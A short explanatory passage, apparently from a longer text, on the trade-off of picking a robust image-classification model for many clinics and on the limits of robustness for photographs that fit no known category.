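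A robust choice usually brings a small loss like this in the expected case. The loss is worth accepting when the mix of known situations varies a lot and the team can state limits for that mix, for example when a company sells one model to hundreds of clinics. Robustness doesn't help the clinic choose a model for unseen situations, because both models have the same assumed error rate there. The 2 percent limit is also only a judgement, so someone still has to count the photographs that fit none of the categories, whichever model the clinic buys.
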